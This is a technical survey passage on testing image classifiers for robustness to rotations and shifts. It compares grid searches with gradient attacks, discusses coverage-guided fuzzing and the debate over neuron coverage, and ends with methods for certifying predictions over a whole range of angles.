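Most of the other differences come from the size of the search space. A tester checking rotation can try all 31 angles. In an adversarial search with a limit of 4/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine values, so the number of possible images has more than 2,900 digits. An attacker can't try them all and needs the gradient to guide the search.

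Invariance tests and adversarial searches cover different sets of images, and neither set contains the other. In an image of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, a sideways shift of one pixel changes every value by 255, yet a person sees the same stripes. An adversarial search that limits the change in each value to 8 would never try that shift. No rotation, meanwhile, produces the faint, noise-like pattern of a gradient attack.

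The difference in access has exceptions. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, search for failures without access to the classifier's internals. A multimodal language model proposes changes of background, weather, material or colour, an image editor makes them, and the classifier's outputs guide the next proposals. Conversely, a tester who wants variance matrices for a network's inner layers needs access to those layers as well as the network's outputs.

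An attack might return one picture of a cat, rotated by 17°, that the model classifies as a dog. A profile might show that accuracy starts to fall at 12° and that the model has misclassified 8% of cat pictures by 17°. The single picture proves that the model isn't perfectly invariant, but the profile is more useful to someone deciding how firmly to mount a camera. Liao and colleagues regard attacks that rotate or shift a picture as closer to invariance testing than gradient attacks are, but they still separate finding pictures that fool the model from evaluating it.

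A model's pass is harder to interpret when the test is an attack than when it is a grid. Researchers often use AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, at a single value of ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) objects that this gives no evidence of how close the attacks came to the worst possible change, so a stronger attack might still break a model that passed. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) adds that the score depends on the attack as well as the model, so a higher-scoring model may not be more robust. A full grid gives an exact result for the tested pictures and angles, but no information about the angles in between. Covering those angles requires a mathematical guarantee, the subject of a later section.

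### Searching for the worst rotation

The two methods meet when someone searches a transformation family for the version of each picture that does the most damage. If T(x; u, v, θ) rotates picture x by θ and shifts it by u pixels across and v down, and y is the correct label, the search looks for the values that make

L(T(x; u, v, θ), y)

as large as possible. The result is an adversarial example, and the share of pictures for which no such example turns up is an estimate of worst-case accuracy.

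Logan Engstrom and four colleagues at MIT ran the best-known search of this kind in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, which they released in 2017 and published in 2019. Some of their CIFAR-10 results appeared earlier, as an example of how worst-case accuracy depends on the grid. They also tested networks on MNIST and ImageNet over the same range, with rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of about a tenth of the picture, and compared three ways of searching it:

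- The full grid of 775 rotations and shifts.
- Ten random combinations, of which they kept the one the network handled worst.
- A gradient search that started from a random combination and took 200 steps, each 1% of the range. It followed the slope of the loss with respect to the angle and the two shifts, not the pixels.

The table shows the accuracy of the standard networks, which had no special training for rotation.

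| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random change | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random changes | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Full grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 steps of gradient search lowered accuracy about as much as one random change. Gradient search, the normal method for pixel attacks, would have led to an estimate of 63% for the CIFAR-10 network's worst-case accuracy, which was actually at most 3%.

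### Why ten random tries beat the gradient

The researchers plotted the loss for a few pictures against the angle and the shift. The surface had many separate peaks, most of them low. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops there. If it starts at 4° and there is a small peak at 6°, where the network still answers correctly, the search ends at 6° even if the network fails badly at 19°. The steps weren't too short, since 200 steps of 1% could have crossed the whole range twice. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the slope gives the search little direction.

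Random tries don't get stuck because each one is independent of the others. If the network fails on a picture in a fifth of the range, ten random tries have an 89% chance of finding a failure. If it fails in only a twentieth, the chance is still 40%.

Pixel attacks also climb to local peaks, but in earlier experiments those peaks tended to be about equally high, so it matters little which one the search reaches. The number of dimensions probably contributes to the difference too. In the earlier example, the gradient's advantage over random noise came from adding up 3,072 small effects. With only three parameters, the same calculation gives an advantage of √3, or about 1.7, which is easily lost on a bumpy surface.

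Interpolation adds a complication of its own. When software shifts a picture by a fraction t of a pixel, bilinear interpolation changes a pixel of value b, between neighbours a and c, by

t(c - a)/2 + |t|(a - 2b + c)/2.

With values of 100, 200 and 100, this is -100|t|. A shift of a tenth of a pixel in either direction darkens the middle pixel by 10, and the graph has a sharp corner at zero. A straight line through that corner with the average of the two slopes is flat, so it predicts no change. Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, show that these corners also make rotations and shifts interact. They tried to predict which tiny combined movements would change a classifier's label on 256 photographs. When they calculated the effects of rotation and shifting separately and added them, 11.97% of the predictions were wrong. Treating the movements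 jointly reduced that to 10.23%. The improvement is modest and the movements were fractions of a pixel, so these corners are unlikely to be the main reason gradient search failed over a range of 60°.

A search can also be systematic without using gradients. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes GeoRobust, a tool that divides the range into thirds and tests the middle of each part. It then keeps dividing the parts that might still contain the worst case, either because the model did badly in the middle or because the part is still large. On a ResNet-50 network that labelled 74% of the original ImageNet pictures correctly, the researchers combined rotations of up to 20°, shifts of up to a tenth of the picture and size changes of up to 10%. Accuracy fell to 46% under both GeoRobust and a grid search, and to 49% under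 random tries. For one or two parameters, then, a tester loses little by running a plain grid. GeoRobust is more useful when there are more parameters and the grid becomes too large to run.

### Two possible explanations for the failures

The networks in the 2017 experiment might have failed because part of the object had left the frame. To check, the researchers added black padding around each picture, trained new networks on the padded pictures, and repeated the test. The new networks had the same weakness. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy was 91.8% on the unmoved pictures and 6.6% over the full grid, only slightly better than the 2.8% without padding. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 73.6% to 15.4%, worse than the 31.4% without padding.

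This control rules out missing content as the main cause, but not every effect of the rendering. The tilted picture now has slanted edges against the black padding, which the network never saw in training, and the software still interpolates. The upright controls described earlier, such as painting black corners onto an unrotated picture, test for such effects.

Training networks to resist pixel attacks did not reliably help with rotations and shifts, though it should have if the networks were fragile in general. A CIFAR-10 network trained on pixel-bounded adversarial examples scored 6.0% over the full grid, against 2.8% for the standard network, and its accuracy on the original pictures was 12 points lower. On MNIST, the same kind of training lowered the score from 26.0% to 1.2%. Most of that drop came from shifts. On shifts alone, the score fell from 89.8% to 34.1%, while on rotations alone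 it barely changed.

GeoRobust gave a similar result on ImageNet in 2023. Inception v3, an older convolutional network, scored 28.2% under the worst combination of transformations that the tool found, and an adversarially trained version scored 30.6%. A developer therefore can't use a good score against pixel attacks as evidence of invariance to rotation. For colour changes, *TaFD* (2026) argues that there is a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness, which a later section examines. In 2017, training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts did improve robustness to those transformations.

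### The average or the worst case

The standard CIFAR-10 network was right 60.9% of the time under random changes and 2.8% of the time in the worst case. Which figure to use depends on where the changes come from. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a study of robustness testing under the EU's AI Act, separates robustness to changes that arise by themselves in use (natural robustness) from robustness to deliberate manipulation (adversarial robustness).

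In ordinary use, people take photographs at whatever angle they happen to hold the camera. If all the tested changes are equally likely, the network labels about 61 in 100 photographs correctly. The worst-case figure would apply only if every photograph had the angle and position hardest for the network, which would not happen by chance. For a program that sorts holiday pictures, the average, weighted by how often each angle occurs, is the better guide. Choosing a model by its worst case could mean accepting more everyday mistakes to avoid ones that almost never happen.

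Rare failures matter more when a single error can cause serious harm. A model that fails on one picture in 10,000 makes 100 mistakes a day if it processes a million pictures a day. That is tolerable when sorting holiday photographs but not when detecting pedestrians. A camera on a moving vehicle also photographs the same obstacle many times as it approaches. If the model fails to recognise the obstacle at one angle in a hundred, its average accuracy on that obstacle is 99%, but over 100 frames at independent random angles, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Whether one failure matters depends on the rest of the system, since a vehicle that combines many frames may still detect the obstacle.

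Worst-case accuracy is the natural measure against a deliberate attacker, because the attacker picks the angle. Ten random tries, with no knowledge of the network's internals, cut the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 20.1%, so the right figure depends on how many tries an attacker gets before someone notices. Attackers also aren't limited to rotation, so a high worst-case score under rotation is weak evidence of security. When the 2017 researchers added pixel-bounded changes to rotations and shifts, the losses in accuracy roughly added up.

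Averages can overstate robustness in tests of pixel attacks, too. *Auto-ART* (2026) attacked ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, under several norms. Accuracy averaged over the norms was 11.2 percentage points higher than worst-case accuracy.

In a common case between pure chance and deliberate attack, the changes are random but the tester doesn't know how often each occurs. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes estimating the chance of a correct answer under the least favourable distribution of changes, for cases such as sensor vibration and unsophisticated random attacks. On a grid of angles, if the same distribution applies to every picture, the lowest possible average accuracy is the accuracy at the worst single angle, because the least favourable distribution puts all its weight there. If the distribution can differ from picture to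 picture, the lowest possible average falls to the worst-case accuracy. For Model B in the earlier ten-picture example, these figures are 90% and 50%.

The gap between them shows how much accuracy depends on whether the angle is linked to the picture's content. A sagging camera tilts every scene alike, so the accuracy at the worst single angle is a sensible lower estimate. If people tend to tilt their phones for particular subjects, such as tall buildings, that estimate may be too high.

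### What tests of current models have found

The 2.8% figure comes from a 2017 network, and newer models generally do better, though not uniformly. When Wang, Xu and colleagues ran GeoRobust on 18 ImageNet classifiers in 2023, accuracy under the worst combination it found ranged from 10.6% for a small ResNet to 65.6% for the large version of BEiT, a transformer that scored 85.6% on the original pictures. Transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate, are now the dominant design. *Lost in Translation* (2024) showed that small, realistic shifts could still cause large swings in the probability that DINOv2, a large pretrained transformer, assigned to the true label.

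In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) searched a grid of 169 shifts for the worst one, moving pictures 224 pixels wide by up to 6 pixels in each direction. Pixels that moved off one edge reappeared at the opposite edge, so no content was lost. XCiT-Small, a transformer with some convolutional layers, labelled 82.0% of the original ImageNet pictures correctly. It kept its label for 91.4% of pictures after one random shift, but only 70.9% were labelled correctly under every shift in the grid. About one picture in nine was therefore labelled correctly in its original position but incorrectly after some shift of less than 3% of the picture's width in each direction.

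They also tested two modified versions. One had a component that made it exactly invariant to whole-pixel shifts, and it scored 81.3% on both the original pictures and the whole-pixel grid. Its score fell to 78.2% on a grid with half-pixel steps, a weakness that the whole-pixel test could not have revealed. Michaeli and Soudry redesigned the other version to filter out the false patterns that arise when a network reduces resolution. Its score fell only from 81.8% to 81.1% on the half-pixel grid, but it took 487 hours to train, compared with 69 for the ordinary network.

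Gradient search has also failed outside classification. In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) of Airbus tested a system that helps an aircraft land. A network finds the four corners of the runway in a camera picture, and a geometric program calculates the aircraft's position from them. The researchers rotated 100 pictures by up to 30° in either direction and filled the empty corners this left by reflection. They counted a failure when the calculated position was wrong by more than 1,000 metres.

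A modern gradient attack did no better than random search when only the roll varied, and worse when contrast varied as well. GeoRobust found the most failures at every range of angles. With rolls of up to 10° and moderate changes in contrast, the median error the gradient attack produced levelled off at around 500 metres, while GeoRobust passed 1,000 metres within two seconds of searching per picture. The system was most fragile close to the runway. Within about 2,600 metres, GeoRobust could make it fail on over 90% of pictures with rolls of up to around 15°, compared with around 30° at longer distances.

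Those failures are serious, but the results were already imprecise without rotation. In a separate check on 1,000 unrotated pictures, the median error was between 200 and 240 metres, depending on the geometric program.

Viewpoint also remains a problem. In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) ranked views of computer-drawn objects from easy to hard and found that the accuracy of a fine-tuned version of CLIP fell steeply as the views got harder. They attribute such failures partly to "photographer's bias", people's tendency to post pictures of upright, well-lit objects. Their remedy, almost an adversarial search in reverse, generates several transformed versions of each picture and passes on the one that looks most like a typical photograph. This made accuracy much steadier across viewpoints, but Singhal and colleagues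 warn that always choosing the same view doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

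## How invariance testing differs from coverage-guided fuzzing

A grid of angles can only reveal failures under changes the tester listed in advance. Coverage-guided fuzzing searches more widely by generating thousands of altered inputs and using signals from inside the tested system to choose which to alter further. With images, it often rotates, resizes and brightens them as an invariance test does, so people can easily mistake its results for invariance results.

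### Fuzzing ordinary software

Coverage-guided fuzzing was developed to find bugs in conventional programs. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) names AFL and libFuzzer as two of the most popular tools for this. A fuzzer starts with a few valid inputs, changes them at random and runs the program on the results, recording which parts of the code each run executes. If a changed input takes a branch that no earlier input took, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further.

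Keeping those inputs greatly reduces the number of tries needed. Suppose a program crashes only if its input starts with four particular bytes, which it checks one after another. A byte has 256 possible values, so random guessing needs about 256⁴ tries, or 4.3 billion. Now suppose a fuzzer changes one of the four bytes at random in each try. Once the first byte is right, the program takes a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps that input and makes its next changes to it. Each byte takes about 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries, so all four take about 4,100.

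A neural network runs nearly the same code for every picture, and only the numbers it computes change, so code coverage is little help in testing it. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that for most of the networks tested, one random input could execute all the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons, the network's individual units. The paper proposed counting activated neurons instead.

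### The loop for a network

For a picture classifier, the fuzzer repeats these steps:

1. Take a seed, such as a photograph of a cat that the model labels correctly.
2. Alter it, for example by darkening it or turning it by 10°.
3. Run the model on the altered picture.
4. Measure coverage, to see whether the picture caused internal behaviour that no earlier picture had caused.
5. If it did, add the altered picture to the queue of seeds.
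6. If the model's answer breaks a rule, report a failure.

The rule is usually a metamorphic relation, such as "the label must not change".

A picture can increase coverage without failing, or fail without increasing coverage, and tools differ in how they treat the failing ones. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) removes them from the queue. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) instead gives each picture a score of αq + βv, where q is 1 if the picture increased coverage, v is 1 if it failed, and α and β are weights. Pictures with higher scores are more likely to be altered further.

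### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test picture. For a set of pictures X and a network with a set of neurons N,

NC(X) = |{n : out(n, x) > t for some x in X}| / |N|.

In an example from Pei and colleagues, a photograph of a red car activates five of a tiny network's eight neurons, so coverage is 5/8 = 0.625. Suppose a darker copy activates four of those five and one other neuron. Coverage rises to 6/8 = 0.75, so the fuzzer adds the copy to its queue, even if the network still labels it "car". Suppose a copy turned by 20° then activates three neurons that have all fired before. Coverage stays at 0.75, so the fuzzer doesn't add this copy to the queue, but it still reports a failure if the network labels the copy "face".

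Measured coverage depends heavily on the threshold. Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, found that one network's coverage on the same set of pictures was 64.8% at a threshold of 0.25, 56.4% at 0.5 and 2.6% at 0.75.

### What each tool added

**DeepXplore** compares several models trained for the same task, so it needs no labels. If two models label a picture "car" and a third labels it "face", at least one is wrong. To find such pictures, DeepXplore follows gradients, as pixel attacks do. It picks one model and alters the picture to increase

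(the other models' scores for the original class) - λ₁ × (the chosen model's score for it) + λ₂ × (the output of a neuron that has not yet fired),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. One setting lets the tool only brighten or darken the whole picture. With it, Pei and colleagues found a driving network that steered left on one photograph of a road but right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. If all the models make the same mistake, however, DeepXplore reports nothing.

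DeepTest, released in 2018, needs only one model. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), it searches greedily for image transformations that raise the neuron coverage of driving networks. It finds errors by checking metamorphic relations, such as the expectation that a slight blur should barely change the steering angle.

**DeepGauge**, from the same year, measures coverage more finely. Its k-multisection coverage records the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data, splits that range into k equal sections and counts how many sections the test pictures reach. If a neuron's range is 0 to 10 and k is 5, outputs of 1, 3 and 9 reach three of the five sections, or 60%. DeepGauge counts outputs outside the range, such as 12, separately as boundary coverage. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman,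 Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides a tool, DNNCov, that reports these measures together.

TensorFuzz measures coverage by distance instead of by counting neurons. It stores the outputs of a chosen layer, often the logits, for each picture it keeps. A new picture counts as new coverage if its outputs are more than a set distance from the nearest stored outputs. This works for almost any network design, but the tester has to choose the layer and the distance. TensorFuzz alters pictures only by adding random noise, so it doesn't test rotation.

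DLFuzz makes tiny changes to a picture to try to activate selected neurons. Liao describes four ways to select them: by choosing those that fire often, fire rarely, have large outputs, or are close to the activation threshold. Choosing frequently firing neurons misled models most, even though the method is meant to reach unexplored behaviour.

To spread the work over more seeds, DeepHunter lowers a seed's chance of selection as it alters that seed. After g alterations, the probability is 1 - g/γ, down to a fixed minimum, and a larger γ makes it fall more slowly. With γ = 20 and a minimum of 0.1, the probability is 1 for an unaltered seed, 0.5 after ten alterations, and 0.1 from the eighteenth onwards.

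### Where the two methods overlap

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) lists DeepHunter's nine alterations, which include rotation, resizing, shifting and changes of brightness and contrast. An invariance test could use any of them, under the same rule that the label must not change. Both methods therefore rely on the tester's judgement of which changes preserve the label, and black corners or interpolation can make the results of both misleading.

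Fuzzing is more likely than invariance testing to produce unrecognisable pictures, because it may alter the same picture repeatedly, for example by darkening it, then blurring it, then tilting it. Pavlitskaya and colleagues run an acceptance test on most of their alterations and start again from the original if the result has changed too much. Someone should still look at a sample of the reported failures before calling them faults in the model.

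### Why a failure count is not a failure rate

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 upright photographs correctly but mislabels 20 of them when they are rotated by about 10°. An invariance test rotates each photograph once and finds 20 failures, a rate of 2%.

A fuzzer also makes 1,000 rotated versions, all at angles close to 10°, but it doesn't use the photographs equally often. It makes half the versions from 50 photographs that recently activated new neurons, and those 50 happen to include ten of the 20 difficult ones.

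| Photographs | Number | Difficult ones | Versions made | Failures reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured by the fuzzer | 50 | 10 | 500 | 100 |
| All others | 950 | 10 | 500 | about 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 | about 105 |

About 10.5% of the fuzzer's runs fail, five times the true rate, although every failure comes from the same 20 photographs. If the favoured 50 had included none of the difficult ones, the fuzzer would have reported about 11 failures, or 1% of runs. The share of failing runs can therefore be too high or too low, and a tester can't tell which from the list of failures.

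Real fuzzers can use their seeds even more unevenly. Vekariya and colleagues compared three methods of choosing seeds, each starting with every test picture that the model labelled correctly. Averaged over four datasets, 6.99% of the seeds led to a failure with TensorFuzz's method, 64.61% with DeepHunter's, and 77.58% with their own method, Equalized Sampling, which stops using a seed after about 100 alterations. Even if a fuzzer used every seed equally, its results would give a failure rate for everyday use only if the alterations also occurred as often as they do in everyday use.

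The same study shows how misleading accuracy on fuzzed pictures can be. The four tested networks correctly labelled between 74.0% and 99.7% of their ordinary test pictures, but on average only 2.82% of the pictures from the fuzzer's failure lists, because the fuzzer had selected those pictures for being misclassified. The failures are also far from independent. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the 923,289 failures came from at most 7,400 originals, an average of at least 124 failures per original.

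### The dispute over neuron coverage

In ordinary software, tests cannot reveal a bug in a line of code they never execute. The case for neuron coverage is less direct. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes the underlying assumption as the idea that exploring more of a model's behaviour makes finding errors more likely. Pei and colleagues themselves warned that high coverage alone might not expose many errors.

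One objection is that neuron coverage is too easy to achieve. Odena and Goodfellow cite a finding that 25 random MNIST images activate nearly all of a digit classifier's neurons. After that, coverage can hardly guide a search, because almost no new input adds to it. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that failures in unusual cases can still turn up after coverage reaches 100%. Liao cites research in which coverage didn't change significantly as error rates rose from 0.01% to 10%.

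Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether coverage correlates with robustness across 100 networks. They trained 25 on MNIST or CIFAR-10, then made the other 75 by attacking each network in three ways and retraining a copy on the images each attack produced. They compared each network's coverage on the standard test images with its CLEVER score, an estimate of the smallest pixel change that could fool it.

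Kendall's rank correlation between neuron coverage and CLEVER, a robustness score, was between -0.16 and -0.29. This statistic is the share of network pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A value of -0.2 means 40% of pairs are ranked in the same order and 60% in opposite orders, so networks with higher coverage tended to be slightly less robust. When networks were retrained, increases in coverage did not go with increases in robustness either.

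This is good evidence against using coverage as a sign that a network is robust to pixel attacks. It's weaker evidence about fuzzing for rotation failures, because CLEVER doesn't measure robustness to rotation. Comparing networks on the same pictures also doesn't show whether pictures that reach new neurons are more useful for testing one particular network, which is what a tester usually wants to know.

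Yang and colleagues collected pictures that networks misclassified after DeepHunter altered them. They retrained some networks on the pictures that had activated new neurons and others on the pictures that hadn't. The two sets of networks did not differ significantly on 11 measures of quality (p-values from 0.079 to 0.487), though the test could have missed a small benefit from activating new neurons. Gradient attacks exposed more failures than DeepHunter did, but they change pixels individually, so this is no reason to use them for rotation. Training on gradient attacks lowered accuracy on DeepHunter's pictures.

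Pavlitskaya and colleagues compared testing with and without coverage. They tested YOLOv3, a network that detects objects, on photographs of crowds. They counted a failure when an alteration cut the network's detection score to 60% or less of the original (30% in a stricter version), and in some runs they also required the altered picture to increase coverage. They then retrained the network on the failures. The table gives the average improvement in the network's scores for runs that used ordinary alterations, such as brightness changes and small shifts.

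| Tested on | Coverage required | Coverage ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| Corrupted pictures | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Adversarial pictures | 60.3% | 63.5% |

Requiring coverage brought no clear benefit. Only two of the ten networks behind these averages had no coverage requirement, so the small differences in the table may be due to chance.

### Newer measures

Defenders of coverage have mostly responded by proposing better measures. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) acknowledge the poor results and propose Neural Coverage (NLC), which measures how widely a whole layer's outputs spread and how they vary together. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its output.

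Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that adding tests can lower NLC. If two pictures give a neuron outputs of 10 and -10, the variance is 100. Adding pictures with outputs of 5 and -5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger set tests everything the smaller one did. Yuan and colleagues had suggested counting a picture only if it raises the value, but then the result depends on the order in which pictures are added. If the 10 and -10 pictures come first, the other two are rejected and the value stays at 100. If the 5 and -5 pictures come first, all four are kept and the value is 62.5. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the value by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

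They also point out that coverage differs from the ability to reveal faults. A test set made up entirely of strange cases may reveal many faults while covering little of the model's normal behaviour. This is a fair defence of using coverage to record what a test set has exercised, but it doesn't support using coverage to search for failures.

Other measures don't count neurons. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) calls these measures non-structural. Latent Space Class Dispersion (LSCD), which Vekariya and Pretschner helped to develop, measures how far a picture's features are from the average features of its class in the training data. A fuzzer using LSCD keeps an altered picture if it is further from that average than the picture it was made from.

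### What FuzzInsight adds

In 2025, Guo and colleagues still listed the link between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge. In FuzzInsight, a 2026 comparison, Vekariya and colleagues ran all 84 combinations of seven coverage measures, three ways of choosing seeds and four datasets, each for up to 15,000 rounds.

The measures differed far more in running time than in results. Fuzzing took an average of about two hours with LSCD, 19 hours with neuron coverage and 52 hours with k-multisection coverage. On all four datasets, the failures found with LSCD activated more neurons than those found with neuron coverage itself (66.2% against 63.1% on CIFAR-100). Retraining also improved the networks by similar amounts whichever measure was used.

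The choice of seeds could matter much more. On CIFAR-100, retraining on failures from Equalized Sampling raised accuracy on new fuzzed pictures by 84 percentage points. With TensorFuzz's seed selection, the gain was 24 points, and accuracy on the original test pictures fell by 43 points.

All 84 set-ups used some coverage measure, so FuzzInsight can't show whether coverage helps at all. Seven guides might perform alike because all of them work or because none does. The two studies that compared failures with and without a gain in coverage, by Yang and colleagues and by Pavlitskaya and colleagues, found no clear benefit. For now, a tester might reasonably keep the queue varied with a coverage measure that takes little compute, but shouldn't present high coverage as evidence that a model is robust.

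### Choosing between them, and using both

An invariance test is better than coverage-guided fuzzing for estimating how often a model fails at each angle, and for comparing two models or two versions of one. It tests every model on the same pictures at the same angles. A coverage-guided fuzzer chooses pictures based on how they activate the tested model's neurons, so it tests two models on different pictures, and the model with fewer reported failures may have been tested on easier ones.

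Fuzzing is more useful when there are too many combinations to test in a grid. If each of DeepHunter's nine alterations had five strengths, plus the option of no change, there would be 6⁹ combinations, or about ten million, for each picture. A fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them, but it may find failures that nobody would have thought to test for.

Coverage-guided fuzzing can also find faults that have nothing to do with invariance. Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with deliberately poor code to calculate its loss. No image in MNIST triggered a numerical error, but TensorFuzz quickly found altered images that did. Fuzzing can also supply training data, as in Sensei, which a later section covers.

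The two methods work well in sequence. Suppose a fuzzer reports 300 failures, and 240 of them combine darkening with a rotation of more than 12°. The tester can then take 1,000 new photographs, chosen without the fuzzer, and test each at every combination of five brightness levels and seven angles, which takes 35,000 runs. If the model fails on 15% of the photographs when they are both dark and tilted, but on only 3% under either change alone, the fuzzer has found an interaction that separate tests would have missed. If the model fails on only 1% when they are both dark and tilted, most of the failures the fuzzer reported probably came from a few unusual photographs.

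The tester can also run the grid first and then the fuzzer. If the grid shows accuracy falling between 10° and 15°, the tester can restrict the fuzzer to those angles and look for what the failing pictures have in common. Before relying on a coverage measure that takes a lot of computation, it is worth comparing it with keeping altered pictures at random, by running the fuzzer for the same number of rounds each way and counting how many different seeds lead to failures.

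## Proving that a prediction holds over a whole range

A model that labels a cat correctly when the image is rotated by 3° and by 4° may still get it wrong at 3.5°. Smaller steps still leave untested values between them, and failures can be scattered across the range. Pei and colleagues changed a photograph's brightness by every whole number from −100 to 100. The changes that altered the label given by MobileNet, a small ImageNet classifier, followed no obvious pattern.

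A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a prediction holds for every value in a range, or holds with a stated probability. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the model labels correctly and the method can certify. It is a lower limit on worst-case accuracy over the range, while a grid search gives an upper limit because it may miss failures between the values it tests.

### Trying every distinct picture

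Pei and colleagues' method, VeriVis, tests every distinct rotated version of a picture, which is possible only when the software rounds pixel positions. As the angle grows, a pixel moves along an arc around the centre, but its rounded position changes only when the arc crosses a line halfway between two rows or two columns. VeriVis calculates the angle of every such crossing for every pixel and sorts these angles. The picture doesn't change between two neighbouring angles on the sorted list, so one test covers every angle between them.

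When a three-by-three-pixel picture is rotated about its centre by an angle θ, the pixel just to the right of the centre moves from (1, 0) to (cos θ, sin θ). It changes grid position at 30°, when sin θ reaches 0.5, and again at 60°, when cos θ falls to 0.5. A corner pixel changes position at 24.3° and 65.7°. By symmetry, the other pixels change at the same angles, so four critical angles divide the range from 0° to 90° into five stretches. The picture stays the same within each stretch, so five runs of the model are enough to check every angle in a quarter turn.

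Real pictures need far more angles. For rotations of up to 2° either way, the maximum is 8,370 for pictures 100 pixels square, 95,496 for 224 pixels and 225,552 for 299. The paper's introduction gives 95,496 for 299-pixel pictures, which is the source of the number given earlier. The count grows roughly as the cube of the side, because a larger picture has more pixels and each moves along a longer arc. Checking rotations of one picture on VGG-19, a large network of the time, took about 12 minutes on the researchers' laptop. Checking brightness took five seconds, because the range from -100 to 100 holds only about 200 different changes.

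In the search over ten photographs, the six ImageNet classifiers changed their label at an average of between 8,783 and 45,643 critical angles per photograph, all within 2° of upright. For VGG-19 the average was 25,308, or about 27% of the maximum number of angles. One photograph that fails at almost every angle can raise the average, so these counts are weak evidence of how many photographs fail. For brightness, VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many failures as a gradient search.

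Pei and colleagues also tested MobileNet on 100,000 pictures and counted those with no failures. On average, 31.7% passed. The four changes tested were median smoothing, two operations that thicken or thin bright areas, and reflection, so this result doesn't cover rotation.

Enumeration needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on commercial services. At the $0.001 per query that Pei and colleagues paid, testing 95,496 angles would cost about $95 per picture. They left rotation out of their tests of such services. A more serious limit is that enumeration depends on the rounding rule. Most software interpolates instead, so almost every tiny turn slightly changes some pixel value, and there are far too many pictures to try.

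### Enclosing every possible pixel value

Bounding methods handle interpolated pictures by reasoning about all the angles at once. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, explain how DeepG, a tool from 2019, does this. As the angle changes, each pixel's value traces a curve. DeepG encloses the curve between two straight lines, in three steps:

1. It samples some angles and fits a line that lies below the curve at all of them, with the smallest average gap. This line may still cross the curve between samples.
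2. It calculates a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the gap between curve and line can change.
3. It lowers the line far enough to be safe everywhere.

Suppose the gap between the brightness and the proposed lower line can change by at most 20 levels per degree, and the tool checks the middle of pieces 0.1° wide. Every angle is within 0.05° of a checked one, so the gap there can be at most 20 × 0.05 = 1 level smaller than at the nearest check. If the smallest gap found is zero, lowering the line by one level makes it a true lower limit. With pieces a tenth as wide, lowering it by a tenth of a level is enough. The same procedure gives an upper line.

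A verifier then carries the limits through the network, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for "cat" is above the highest possible score for every other class, the network predicts "cat" at every angle in the range.

The limits usually widen as they pass through the network. Suppose a unit computes 2p - q, where p lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and q between 0.1 and 0.3. Treated separately, these ranges allow any result from 0.5 to 1.1. But if p and q both depend on the angle so that q always equals p - 0.3, the true range is only 0.7 to 0.9. Limits expressed as linear functions of the angle preserve some of this connection, which plain ranges lose. A prediction may therefore hold at every angle in the range and still not be certified, because the method may have allowed for combinations of pixel values that no rotation produces.

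There are several ways to tighten the limits. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) reports upper and lower pixel limits about 40% closer together than DeepG's on 100 handwritten digits. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) replaces each single line with several joined segments. The simplest way is to split the range into smaller pieces. On handwritten digits rotated by up to 30° either way, Cohen and colleagues certified 86% of pictures when they split the range into 6° pieces and 98% with 1° pieces. The network labelled only 98% correctly to begin with, so even smaller pieces could not raise the figure further.

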